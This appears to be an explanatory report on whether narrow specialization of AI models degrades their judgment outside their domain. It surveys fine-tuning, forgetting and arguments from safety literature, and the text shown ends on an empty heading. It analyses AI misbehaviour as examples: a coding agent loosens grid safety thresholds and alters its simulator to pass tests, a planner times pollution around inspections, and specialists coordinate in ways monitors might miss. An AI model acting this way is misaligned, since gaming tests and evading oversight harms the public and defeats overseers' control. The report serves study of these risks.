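# Does narrow specialization of highly capable models degrade their judgment outside their domain?

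## What specialization, domain and judgment mean here

Specialization means concentrating training or practice on one domain, such as medicine, tax law or the game of Go. People specialize through years of study, while developers of artificial intelligence specialize a model by training it on material from one field. For example, on December 4, 2026, Google launched MedGemma 2, a health model that it trained to parse electronic health records and medical literature (Hughes, 2026, *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers*). People usually also ask such a model questions that its makers didn't have in mind. A patient may ask it about a medicine and then about a landlord, and the training that improved its answers about medicines might have made its answers about landlords worse.

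People disagree about how specialization affects safety. One view is that a capable system needs broad experience to be safe. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, leans that way by counting limited knowledge and a lack of wisdom, along with harmful values, among the main causes of unsafe AI. The opposite view is that narrow systems are safer, and Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* accordingly proposes very advanced systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific". A third view is that narrowness itself has little effect and that the content and method of the training matter more. The dispute is hard to follow without fixed terms, because people use "worse outside its field" for at least four different things.

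### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training a large language model. Developers collect an enormous and varied body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the token that actually came next more probable. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole collection. The procedure is the same for every subject, so texts on case law, recipes and cardiology all adjust the same parameters.

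Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of one such model family in *Olmo 3*, which gives a sense of the stages' relative sizes. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Next came a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, weighted towards code, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and then a stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens that accustomed the model to long documents. These three stages took about 47 days for the larger model, and everything afterwards took about nine.

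A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to recognize and respond to instructions. Developers show it requests paired with good answers, and it learns to predict the answers. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model produces its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score may come from a reward model, a separate network that has learned from thousands of human rankings which answers people prefer, or from a program that checks whether the code runs or the sum is right. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, says that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reinforcement against a checking program teaches judgment, though this is a narrower sense of "judgment" than the one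 used below. Because new training can destroy the model's existing language abilities, the usual reinforcement method also limits how much each update can change the model.

Narrow fine-tuning is further training of this kind on data from a single task or domain. It takes far less computation than the training that precedes it. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) turned a general 70-billion-parameter model into a medical one in about three hours on 64 processors.

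### Two routes to a specialist

A developer can specialize a model by training it on one domain from the start. The purest example is a Go program trained only on Go positions, but some language models have also been trained only on biomedical text. A developer can also narrow a general model, either by continuing its pretraining on text from the field or by fine-tuning it. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg et al., 2024) describes narrowing as the common practice in medicine, with a medical version typically following soon after each more capable general model.

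Developers can narrow a model in very different ways, even when they all call the result a "medical model". Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used plain supervised fine-tuning on some 534,000 medical examples. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), on the predecessor of the model launched in December 2026, describes a gentler approach. Google trained the text-only version, with 27 billion parameters, to imitate a larger model's answers to medical questions, and then applied reinforcement learning. It gave the smaller version, which also reads images, further pretraining on a mixture in which medical images had a weight of only 10 percent and the rest was the general material the model had started from.

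The two routes also differ in whether the model had knowledge outside its domain to lose. Unlike the Go program, a general model knew some law before it was narrowed, so anyone can compare it with its earlier version to see whether it has forgotten any.

### Domain and judgment

*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) defines a domain as a joint probability distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and outcomes Y, and a domain shift as a difference between the distribution a model learned from and the one it later encounters. The questions can differ, as they do between courts and clinics. The right answer to the same question can also differ. For example, a "complaint" is a symptom in a clinic and the opening document of a lawsuit in an American court.

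The formula does not, however, specify where a domain such as medicine ends. Ramponi and Plank (2020), in *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, found no common ground on what constitutes a domain, and asked whether Twitter is one. Plank had earlier called the word "overloaded", in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016), because it covers topic, genre, style, medium and more. As a working definition, this report takes a domain to be the range of tasks and situations on which a person or model was trained or has practiced.

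Even this needs a qualification for a narrowed general model, since its pretraining very probably included plenty of law. The *MedGemma Technical Report* labels some of its medical tests "out of distribution", meaning that no stage of development used their data. It doesn't classify its general tests either way, because the pretraining data is so large that it is difficult to tell whether it included similar material. For such a model, "outside its domain" therefore means outside the domain of its narrow training, even though the model may have processed similar material in pretraining.

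Judgment here means weighing the considerations that matter in a case, including whether one is competent to decide it. Part of this is in Kant's early definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Aesthetics and Teleology* gives as the capacity to distinguish "whether something falls under a given rule". But many cases fall under several conflicting rules, or under none. Askell and colleagues contrast good judgment with rule-following and describe it as the ability to adapt to new situations and weigh competing considerations. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) adds knowledge of one's own limits, giving the example of a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history.

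Most tests of language models measure something much narrower than judgment. The three general tests that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues ran are typical: MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and IFEval (whether the answer obeys explicit instructions). A lower score on these tests suggests that judgment may have worsened, but it hardly measures judgment.

### One legal question, four effects

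Suppose a user tells a general model fine-tuned for medicine that their landlord will not repair a damp wall and that their child has begun to wheeze. The user asks whether it is all right to stop paying rent. Where they live, the law requires written notice first, and tenants who skip it risk eviction.

The medical training may improve the model's answer about the wheeze and leave its answer about the rent unchanged. Transfer is the effect, good or bad, of learning one thing on performance at another, and in this case it is zero. Transfer can also be positive. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a model fine-tuned to estimate hidden quantities from sparse observations about sports also made smaller errors than its base model on health-care cases. However, the same pipeline generated both sets, so the tasks differed much more in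 subject than in form.

Or the model may have lost an ability it had before it was trained on something new, which is called forgetting. It mentioned the written notice before the medical training, but now no phrasing of the question gets it to do so. This can happen because medicine and law share the same parameters. *LegalOne* (2026), a report on a family of legal models, attributes forgetting to a "capacity bottleneck", meaning that a small model has too little room for both the new knowledge and the old.

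From outside, a change of conduct can look the same as a loss of ability. The model can still produce the notice rule, but it writes four paragraphs on mold and asthma, recommends a pediatrician and never addresses the rent. Conduct includes format, length, tone and willingness to answer. At the extreme, it includes emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task leads to harmful conduct on unrelated prompts. Test scores can easily reflect conduct rather than ability. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a general model fine-tuned to reason in Greek dropped from 75.7 to 68.0 on a set of English tests. Further training to repair the answer format raised its score to 76.7, above where it started, so it had not lost any English ability. On the Greek tests, the same repair recovered only 4.1 of 7.3 lost points, so some real forgetting may remain there. A change of conduct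 can also look like a gain in ability. One of the general models that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues fine-tuned on medicine gained 16.2 points on MMLU-Pro, mostly because the scoring program had been unable to read 40.7 percent of the original model's answers and could read nearly all of the new ones.

The final issue is confidence. The model tells the user they may stop paying at once, as confidently as it answers questions about inhalers. This can do harm even if specialization did not reduce its legal ability, since it may always have been poor at tenancy law. The model remains confident where its competence is low, and the user cannot tell. There is some evidence that specialization can make this worse. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared UltraMedical, a medical fine-tune, with its general counterpart on two tests of medical jargon. The medical model scored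 lower and was more overconfident about the terms of its own field. That result covers a single small model inside its domain, so it does not show whether the same happens with tenancy law.

These distinctions matter in practice because fixing the answer format will not restore a rule the model has forgotten, and more legal training may leave its overconfidence unchanged.

### What to compare a specialist with

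Whether a specialist counts as degraded depends on what stands beside it. These scores are invented:

| Model | Medical test | Legal test |
|---|---|---|
| General model, before medical training | 70 | 60 |
| The same model after medical training | 85 | 60 |
| The general model after equal extra training across many fields | 74 | 66 |

The specialist scores 85 in medicine and 60 in law, but its law score was also 60 before it specialized. The gap between the two subjects grew from 10 points to 25 because its medicine score rose from 70 to 85. The tests may also differ in difficulty, in which case subtracting one score from the other means little. A gap between scores inside and outside the field, however large, is therefore not evidence of degradation.

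The specialist scores 6 points lower in law than an equally able generalist, one of the same size with as much training. The specialist lost no ability it had, but it lacks some that broad training would have provided. This also counts as degradation, provided the two models really are matched, since a stronger generalist would score higher for reasons unrelated to breadth. This is the only informative comparison for the Go program, because it has no broader earlier version. Much the same is often true of human specialists, since few took a test of general judgment both before and after their training.

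In medicine, the choice of comparison has already overturned results. Jeong and colleagues noted that developers often compared their medical models with models of a different design, or tested them under different conditions. Jeong's team compared each of seven medical language models with the general model it was built from, chose the best prompt for each model separately, and counted a difference only when it was statistically significant. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model won 12.1 percent of the comparisons, tied 49.8 percent and lost 38.2 percent. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and the result does not hold for every later model. In tests by Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma beat its base model by 7.3 points on medical multiple-choice questions.

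Outside their specialty, specialized models sometimes do better than their earlier versions and sometimes worse. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) found that a model fine-tuned on German law gained 2.9 points on ARC-Challenge and showed no change beyond measurement noise on a broad knowledge test. The medical models in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) beat their base versions on non-medical tests. But Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found that the general average fell for four of their six medical models. They also tested two medical models built from the same Gemma 3 base, which makes the comparison unusually clean. The base averaged 66.8 on the three general tests, MedGemma 64.9, and their own fine-tune 60.3. Most of their fine-tune's loss came from instruction following, where its score fell by 20 points, while its school science score rose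 slightly.

Comparing a specialized model with its base can still mislead if the two were tested under different conditions. The *MedGemma Technical Report* puts the larger MedGemma 7.3 points below its base model on MMLU-Pro, but it took the base model's score from earlier published results. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested both models in the same set-up and found a gap of 2.7 points.

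## The argument that capable systems need broad experience to be safe

A medical model that loses a few points on a general test has become less useful, but not obviously more dangerous. The argument for broad experience is that such gaps do become dangerous as systems grow more capable. It has four premises:

1. A capable system will meet cases outside its domain.
2. Deciding those cases well takes knowledge of considerations that the domain never taught.
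3. Narrow training fails to supply that knowledge, or erodes it where the system already had it.
4. Great capability makes the resulting errors large.

If all four claims hold, a capable system with only narrow experience will eventually make large errors. The argument combines claims from several sources. Researchers who study machine wisdom defend the claims about unfamiliar cases, Anthropic defends part of the claim about narrow training, and mathematical work on badly specified objectives supports the claim about capability.

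Whether systems meet unfamiliar cases is an empirical question, and the answer depends as much on the people who deploy them as on the systems. Experiments can settle, model by model, what narrow training supplies or erodes. It is a theorem in some mathematical models that capability enlarges errors, but whether real systems satisfy the assumptions is an empirical question. The claim about what good decisions require is only partly empirical, because it depends on what counts as a good decision. Someone who thinks a chemist's only job is chemistry could accept every experimental result and still deny that ignoring a river was a bad decision.

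The argument also has an unstated assumption that only the system's own broad experience can make up for missing knowledge. The premises show at most that missing knowledge is dangerous. If a human reviewer, or a rule that keeps the system away from unfamiliar cases, can make up for the gap, it does not follow that the system itself needs broad experience.

### A chemistry planner

Suppose a company wants a higher yield of a chemical used in dyes. It has trained an AI planner on several million records of reactions. Each record lists the ingredients, temperature, solvent and yield, but not what happened to the used solvent, what the law allowed, or who lived downwind.

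The planner proposes a chlorinated solvent, a higher temperature and six times as much wash water. The yield rises from 82 to 91 percent. The wash water carries solvent into a river, the plant breaches its permit, and vapor drifts towards a row of houses. The company asked a purely chemical question, but the answer has legal and public health consequences that nothing in the planner's training taught it to weigh. A weaker planner with the same gap would have done less harm, because it would have found only a small adjustment to the temperature.

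In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) gave a general reason to expect such results. When an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, he wrote, an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the solution. This can happen without any hostility towards the river, because cleaning the wash water takes time and energy that could go into yield, and clean water doesn't count towards the objective.

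Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, the objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. If the optimizer settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the objective must be at its minimum. Otherwise, the optimizer could lower one of those attributes a little and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes.

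Their illustration is a system that recommends content, with four attributes whose sum is the total value and whose squares can add up to at most 100. The same arithmetic works for the planner if the attributes are yield, clean water, legal compliance and the neighbors' safety. In this table none of them can fall below zero, and the three that the objective omits fall together:

| Yield | Each of the other three | Total value |
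|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 18.4 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10.0 |

The total rises at first, so the early results look like success. A planner too weak to push the yield past 5 would have left people better off, while the strongest one cuts the total to half its peak. The damage stops there because the cap on the squares holds yield to 10, and pushing the other three attributes below zero would free no more resources for it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that where lowering an attribute always frees resources, the loss can be arbitrarily large if an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, provided that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the same point less formally, warning that optimizing for something merely correlated with the intended result can break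 the correlation, especially as the optimizer becomes more powerful.

Russell qualifies his claim with the word "often." *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts the claim as likely when a system maximizes or minimizes something to an unusual degree, but finds it less obvious when a variable need only reach a plausible value. A planner asked for a yield of at least 85 percent might stop there and leave the river alone. But even a modest target could become dangerous if the company also rewarded the planner for never deviating from it, because suppressing every fluctuation is also an extreme demand.

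All of this concerns what the objective leaves out, which is a separate problem from what the system hasn't learned. The chemistry planner has both problems, because its objective omits the river and its training never covered rivers. Broad experience directly fixes only the lack of knowledge.

### Wisdom and judgment as remedies

Johnson and colleagues come closest to defending the claims about unfamiliar cases. They describe wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis cannot solve. Some of these problems lie far outside the decision-maker's experience or involve choices that alter their preferences. Others involve values that can't be compared on a common scale, outcomes that nobody can list in advance, or processes that change, making past data misleading. Still others involve chaotic systems or require an infeasible amount of computation.

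Wider experience clearly helps with only part of this list. It leaves fewer situations unfamiliar, but it doesn't provide a common measure for a clean river and forty jobs. Johnson and colleagues therefore mainly emphasize metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. A planner with good metacognition would ask where the wash water goes, have some way to choose between trusting its own calculation and deferring to an engineer who knows the site, and reject a plan whose outcome looked absurd.

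They disagree with the simple argument for breadth in training. They think that AI systems could learn useful rules of thumb from experience and from others, but are unlikely to learn metacognition that way, so a system with very broad experience could still be unwise. They suggest training a model directly to recognize when a case calls for, say, intellectual humility, and then to act accordingly. Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiment showing that such training makes a system safer.

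Anthropic also favors judgment. In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues compare Claude to an experienced senior professional, whom people trust to weigh a situation without a rigid checklist. *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic's introduction to the document, adds that models need to understand the reasons for what people ask of them to apply broad principles in new situations. Lawfare called the approach Aristotelian because it puts disposition ahead of rules. Aristotle tied practical wisdom to experience, arguing that a young person can be a good mathematician but not yet practically wise.

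The constitution supports the argument less than this suggests. Askell and colleagues grant that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and make manipulation harder. They favor rules where errors would be so harmful that predictability becomes critical, or where judgment may not be robust enough. Proponents of broad experience worry most about these same cases. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and its preface says that some models built for specialized uses do not fully fit it.

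Askell and colleagues warn that training a model in quite narrow behavior often has broad effects. Their example is the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". If Anthropic trained Claude to follow this rule even when doing so did the person no good, Claude might generalize that it is the kind of entity that puts covering itself ahead of the person's needs. This would change Claude's conduct without removing the knowledge it gained from very broad training. If the warning is right, broad knowledge alone does not protect a model from bad narrow training. Askell and colleagues present the warning as their current understanding and cite no experiment for it.

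### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Suppose the company retrains the planner on toxicology, environmental law and local news. The planner can now predict that the wash water will kill fish. If it still ranks plans by yield alone, it will choose the same plan as before.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe such a case. A coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its objective rewards few outages and good results on simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests. The agent is dangerous because it understands the grid and the tests so well. A less competent agent would struggle to get even one code change accepted.

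Their mathematical model gives the agent full knowledge of how its actions lead to outcomes, together with a fixed objective that only approximates what its designer wants. They prove that a safe result requires

I ≥ D / p

Here, I is the number of bits of information the objective contains about the designer's true preferences, and p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D is a KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It compares the performance that counts as safe with roughly what an agent would achieve by optimizing an arbitrary objective. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes. Any given outcome will probably be unattainable, so the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. By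 comparison, the 5.9 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3 come to very roughly 24 terabytes, at four bytes per token.

The proof assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and they argue that the requirement stays about as large if similar outcomes are about equally attainable. But they still assume that the value of one group reveals nothing about the value of another. Someone who has learned that poisoned rivers are bad can infer something about poisoned wells, and a system might learn such regularities from broad experience. The result is more convincing as a warning about fixed objectives than as an estimate of how much a broadly educated system would need to learn about human preferences.

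A defender of breadth can accept the grid example, because the argument is only that broad experience is necessary for safety, not that it is sufficient. A planner would also harm the neighbors if it gave their health great weight but had never learned that vapor drifts.

Broad knowledge can make a system safer if the system is already disposed to act well, but it doesn't create that disposition. Askell and colleagues want Claude to infer the implicit standards behind a request, including ones the person wouldn't think to mention. A system successfully trained to do this would take "raise the yield" to mean raising it legally and without poisoning anyone, so learning about rivers would change what it does. A system that maximizes a fixed yield score would use the same knowledge only if it helped raise the score.

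Johnson and colleagues try to avoid the problem by aligning systems to the right strategies instead of the "right" values. One such strategy is a bias towards inaction when an act would be harmful under any of several conflicting norms. The advantage is that nobody has to decide first whose values are correct. But the system must still apply the bias when doing so reduces yield, and knowing the strategy does not guarantee that it will. They also point out that people with wise metacognition are more oriented towards the common good, and suggest that wise AI might be too. That is weak evidence about machines, since most people have some concern for others to begin with.

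### Broad knowledge as a means of manipulation

Broad experience includes learning how people flatter, frighten and deceive one another. The retrained chemistry planner could work out from public records when inspectors usually visit, and schedule its dirtiest runs for other days. Johnson and colleagues leave open whether someone could use wise AI for malicious ends, and whether greater wisdom would make this more or less likely.

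Marklund and colleagues recommend limiting a system's capability, which works against giving it broad experience. Their examples are keeping a trained system close to its starting behavior and stopping its training early, and they interpret both methods as restricting what the system learns about its environment. They also prove that, under mild conditions, optimizing a suitable objective that contains very little information can still do better than an uninformed policy if the limits on capability are tight enough.

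Developers cannot leave out all the dangerous knowledge, because a system needs much of it to behave well. For example, a system has to know what frightens patients to avoid frightening them. Narrow training also does little to prevent some kinds of deception, as the grid agent needed only technical skill to defeat its tests. The objection is stronger for persuasion, because a system that knows only software would struggle to talk an engineer out of an inspection. Askell and colleagues do not rely on broad judgment alone, and they consider a fully autonomous AI dangerous because its good behavior would depend on its own values, knowledge and judgment, with no human check.

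### Systems that stay inside their domain

A system that never acts outside its domain may not need judgment there. A Go program, for example, doesn't need to know about river pollution because it only chooses Go moves. This is part of the appeal of proposals for domain-specific AI such as Microsoft's. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model offers some support. If the optimizer doesn't change any attribute the objective omits, and the objective values the remaining attributes correctly, then every gain on the objective is a real gain.

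They add that this is hard to achieve because the set of attributes to protect is presumably large and unknown. The chemistry planner worked only on chemistry, but its recipe still affected the river, and nobody could tell it to leave the river alone until someone had thought of that effect.

If the planner only suggests recipes, and an engineer who knows the site reviews each one, the engineer can supply the breadth the planner lacks. The planner would then not need broad experience of its own, contrary to the argument's conclusion. Johnson and colleagues note that people routinely rely on each other's knowledge in this way, but that it is unclear how well this would work for AI compared with a single extensive body of knowledge.

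Much depends on how much the system can change between reviews. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also model a person who revises the objective at regular intervals. They prove that the optimizer's work then benefits the person, provided that the changes are small enough, the objective covers the attributes that currently matter most, and the optimizer wastes no resources. An engineer who approves one recipe at a time may stay within those limits, but the guarantee no longer applies if the planner redesigns the whole plant between two reviews.

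## The argument that narrow systems are safer

Many of the worst things an AI system could do, such as talking an engineer out of a shutdown or taking over an institution, require some understanding of psychology, politics and the system's own situation, including the fact that people can switch it off. A planner with knowledge only of chemistry, for example, cannot schedule its dirtiest runs around an inspector's visits, because it has no information about inspectors. A system without such knowledge has fewer ways to cause large harm, even if its objective is a poor one.

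Narrow systems should also be easier to test. The planner's inputs are ingredients, temperatures and solvents, so engineers can sample them fairly thoroughly and check the predicted yields in a laboratory. Nobody can do the same for everything people might ask a general assistant. A planner with no concept of a test can't deliberately behave better during one than afterwards. If it can only output recipes, a person can still reject a bad one.

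Some proponents of narrow systems would limit a system's task or its freedom to act, while others would limit what it knows.

### Narrow tasks and limited autonomy

In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman set out the idea of "humanist superintelligence" for Microsoft AI, where he leads the superintelligence team. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human performance. Suleyman worried that people would have to control a system designed to keep getting smarter forever, and he had met nobody with a reassuring answer to how they could. He therefore proposed building systems for specific problems, such as medical diagnosis or clean energy, and restricting their autonomy. He expected a series of domain-specific systems to pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges".

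Suleyman's main example is MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that solved 85 percent of a set of difficult published medical cases. He said human doctors could solve at most about 20 percent of them. This is evidence that a medical system can be very useful, but a diagnostic score doesn't measure how easy the system is to contain. Microsoft AI calls MAI-DxO an "orchestrator", a program that coordinates other models, so how narrow it is depends on those models. Suleyman also plans an AI companion that would help everyone learn, get things done and feel supported. Limits on autonomy might make such a companion safer, but it could hardly do these things without knowing about people.

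In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) distinguishes autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He considers systems with high levels of all three the most dangerous. He argues that society should not build such systems for now, but can build "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of these properties. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, is highly capable but narrow, while an auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and he expects that managing them will take major effort.

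Aguirre would enforce this through law and hardware. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would face strict liability for any harm, but could avoid it by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive. Caps on computing power would reinforce this. They need not stop the best narrow systems, since AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for the language model GPT-4. For systems that act autonomously, he wants a justified numerical estimate of the probability of failure, ideally supported by a mathematical proof that, for example, a person can always shut the system down. In March 2025 he considered such proofs feasible for short programs and simple properties, and hoped that AI proof software would extend them.

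He also admits that the three properties are hard to separate. Increasing one a lot tends to increase the others, and an extremely general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. He makes an exception for some narrow systems, such as an expert virology system, which should face stricter scrutiny even if it only answers questions. Such a system could help someone make a pathogen even if it had no knowledge of politics. A narrow system can cause fewer harms, but the worst of them may still be very large.

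### Specialists taught from nothing

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, wanted to limit knowledge itself, and described how developers might do it. He assumed a difficult situation in which AI systems can already build better AI systems, nobody understands their inner workings, and companies will use them regardless. Developers would give one of these systems an unusual task, which is to build the smallest system that can still learn well. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, and the problem has the form

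minimize length(L), provided that L passes the required tests after suitable teaching

where L is the new learner. Facts take up space and someone can teach them later, so the smallest learner should contain very few. An infant can learn any language but starts without the vocabulary of one. A learner that has never processed any Chinese also has no way to guess the contents of a Chinese dictionary.

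Developers would then teach each copy of this learner a single subject and control all the material it learned from. A copy that designs hypersonic aircraft would learn aerodynamics and structures but no politics. A second round of distillation could remove whatever the job did not require, including the ability to learn. Developers would also return the specialist to a saved state after each task, so it could not combine information from many tasks into a picture of the world.

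Specialized systems would cooperate through narrow interfaces. In Drexler's engineering example, one program discusses requirements with the user in words and sketches, and another turns them into a formal physical specification. Other programs generate designs, test them in simulation and store the good ones in a catalog. The design generators work from the physical specification, so they don't need information about the user.

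However, a system may be able to infer what its training left out. Drexler thinks the limits on inference are sometimes clear, as with vocabulary, but warns that they can be extraordinarily hard to judge for informal knowledge of the world. Maintenance schedules, for instance, might reveal a good deal about how people work and when they make mistakes.

### Systems without models of people

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues for leaving human models out of AI systems. A human model is any learned model of human preferences or thinking, such as a program that predicts whether people would approve of an outcome. The paper's main argument is that a system with such a model is harder to audit.

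Suppose a city asks an AI system to design its mass transit. Reviewers can judge only whether a design looks good to them, not whether it is good. In an invented example, the system produces 100 designs, 50 of them good, and the reviewers approve 45 of the good ones. If the system knows only about transit, perhaps 5 bad designs also get through, so 45 of the 50 approved designs, or 90 percent, are good. If the system has also learned what reviewers like, perhaps 30 bad designs get through, so only 45 of 75, or 60 percent, are good, even though the reviewers were just as careful. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the second system to a student who studies past tests instead of the material.

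Leaving out human models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Developers who keep rejecting and repairing systems until one passes may also end up selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it operates between versions of the system instead of inside the system's own search for a design.

The argument also covers programming errors. If a system has an accurate model of what people want and a bug reverses its objective, the system might pursue what people most want to avoid. The same bug in a system that solves puzzles would probably do less damage. An accurate model of human psychology also makes manipulation easier, since the system can use it to predict which mistakes its overseers will make.

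The case is conceptual, and Kumar and Garrabrant do not consider it decisive. They conclude from it that developers should model people either very well or not at all. The second option would rule out training a system on ordinary human text. They suggest that training in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to produce human models.

### Specialization for the sake of performance

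Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, also favor specialized systems in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, but mainly because they expect such systems to perform better. They argue that a system with limited computing power has less of it for each task if it must cover more tasks. Learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, but it can hurt performance when they compete for the same parameters. The group's best example is AlphaFold, whose developers concentrated on one scientific problem. They argue that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry will probably be worse at proteins than one that folds only proteins.

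For high-stakes fields such as medicine, Goldfeder and colleagues recommend the strongest available specialists, combined where necessary through deliberately engineered coordination. They write that nothing in their argument implies that generality is "bad". Their approach could make the systems more reliable, but they do not argue that a specialist would be less able to deceive people or escape control.

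Their long-term goal may even conflict with the safety argument. They want AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks they can't, and they would measure progress by how fast it learns. Aguirre wants to prevent fully general AI, and his definition of it includes the ability to acquire new skills and carry abilities into new domains. A system that could quickly become a superhuman specialist in any subject would stop being narrow once someone had it learn a new one.

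### General models with narrow uses

AlphaGo can only play Go, while MedGemma is a general model adapted for medicine. Medical fine-tuning is not meant to remove a general model's knowledge of persuasion, politics or AI testing. The model may forget some of this by accident, but such forgetting is not a reliable safeguard.

Many products that companies sell as specialists therefore lack the protection that is supposed to come from knowing nothing outside their field. A chemistry planner trained only on reaction records can't flatter an inspector. A planner fine-tuned from a chatbot might be able to, even if both propose the same recipes, and tests confined to chemistry would not reveal the difference.

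In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) replies that a narrow task does not require narrow knowledge. This is a shift from his earlier report, although he still thinks limits on knowledge can help. In his example, a good machine translator needs to know about sport, chemistry, cultural references and human motives, but its job is still to turn one text into another. He also argues that strongly optimizing a system for a bounded task makes it safer, because spending resources on anything else would make it worse at the task.

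Translation is a persuasive example, but the translator must be confined by its training, which makes it translate whatever text comes in, even a request for something else. The form of its output can't confine it, because a general chatbot also turns one text into another. A brief fine-tune may instill this behavior much less reliably than the sustained optimization Drexler has in mind. A medical model may still answer a question about rent unless something detects that the request is out of scope, and detecting that is difficult.

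For systems that know a lot about people, Drexler suggests choosing the objective so that manipulation brings no benefit. Suppose an AI adviser can offer a client two plans. The first would be worth 10 if the client followed it, but the chance of that is 50 percent. The second would be worth 7, but the adviser can make it sound so attractive that the chance is 90 percent. An adviser optimized for results will offer the second, because 0.9 × 7 is 6.3 and 0.5 × 10 is 5. An adviser optimized for how well a plan would work if the client followed it will offer the first, and persuading the client does not raise its score. Drexler concedes that competition may still favor the more persuasive adviser.

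Aguirre suggests a compromise in which developers spend half of a computing budget on general training and half on a narrow range of tasks. The resulting system would be superhuman in its field, with near-human general intelligence to support it. It would handle unusual cases better than a pure specialist, but it would also know a lot about people. Its safety would depend on limits to its autonomy and on its weaker ability outside the field.

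### When specialists work together

A specialized system usually solves only part of a problem, so people have good reason to combine several. Suppose a company has one system that designs molecules, one that orders supplies, one that writes emails and one that divides a goal into tasks for the others. Each might pass safety tests when tested separately, yet together they could design a toxin, buy the ingredients and persuade a supplier not to ask questions.

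Drexler raised this objection himself in 2015, conceding that a combination of specialists could have "emergent and effectively unconstrained" capabilities. The objection clearly applies to his later model, comprehensive AI services, in which many task-focused systems together provide every service that a single general AI could, including the development of new services. Drexler acknowledges that these services would include building dangerous autonomous agents, and warns that connected services might begin to behave like a single agent without anyone intending it.

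Drexler answers that people can control the connections between systems. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* describes his view that many safety properties could come from the design of the whole system more than from the good behavior of its parts. A system that organizes food production would normally call on services for cooking and delivery. If it called on one for synthesizing neurotoxins, a monitor could raise an alarm. Developers could also have several systems propose answers and others criticize them, so that a single critic could expose a deceptive proposal. Starting each system from the same saved state for every task would make it harder for the systems to develop a joint deception over time. Aguirre similarly wants combinations in which only the whole is both highly general and highly capable, and in which people can monitor how the parts work together.

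These are good reasons to prefer a system with visible parts, but the safety comes from the monitoring and the independent checks. If the company connected its four specialists without these safeguards, their narrowness would offer little protection. The safeguards can also fail. A monitor that looks for neurotoxins may miss a harmful plan made up entirely of ordinary requests. Drexler considers diversity among the critics essential, but critics fine-tuned from the same general model could share the same blind spots.

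### Ignorance of what harms people

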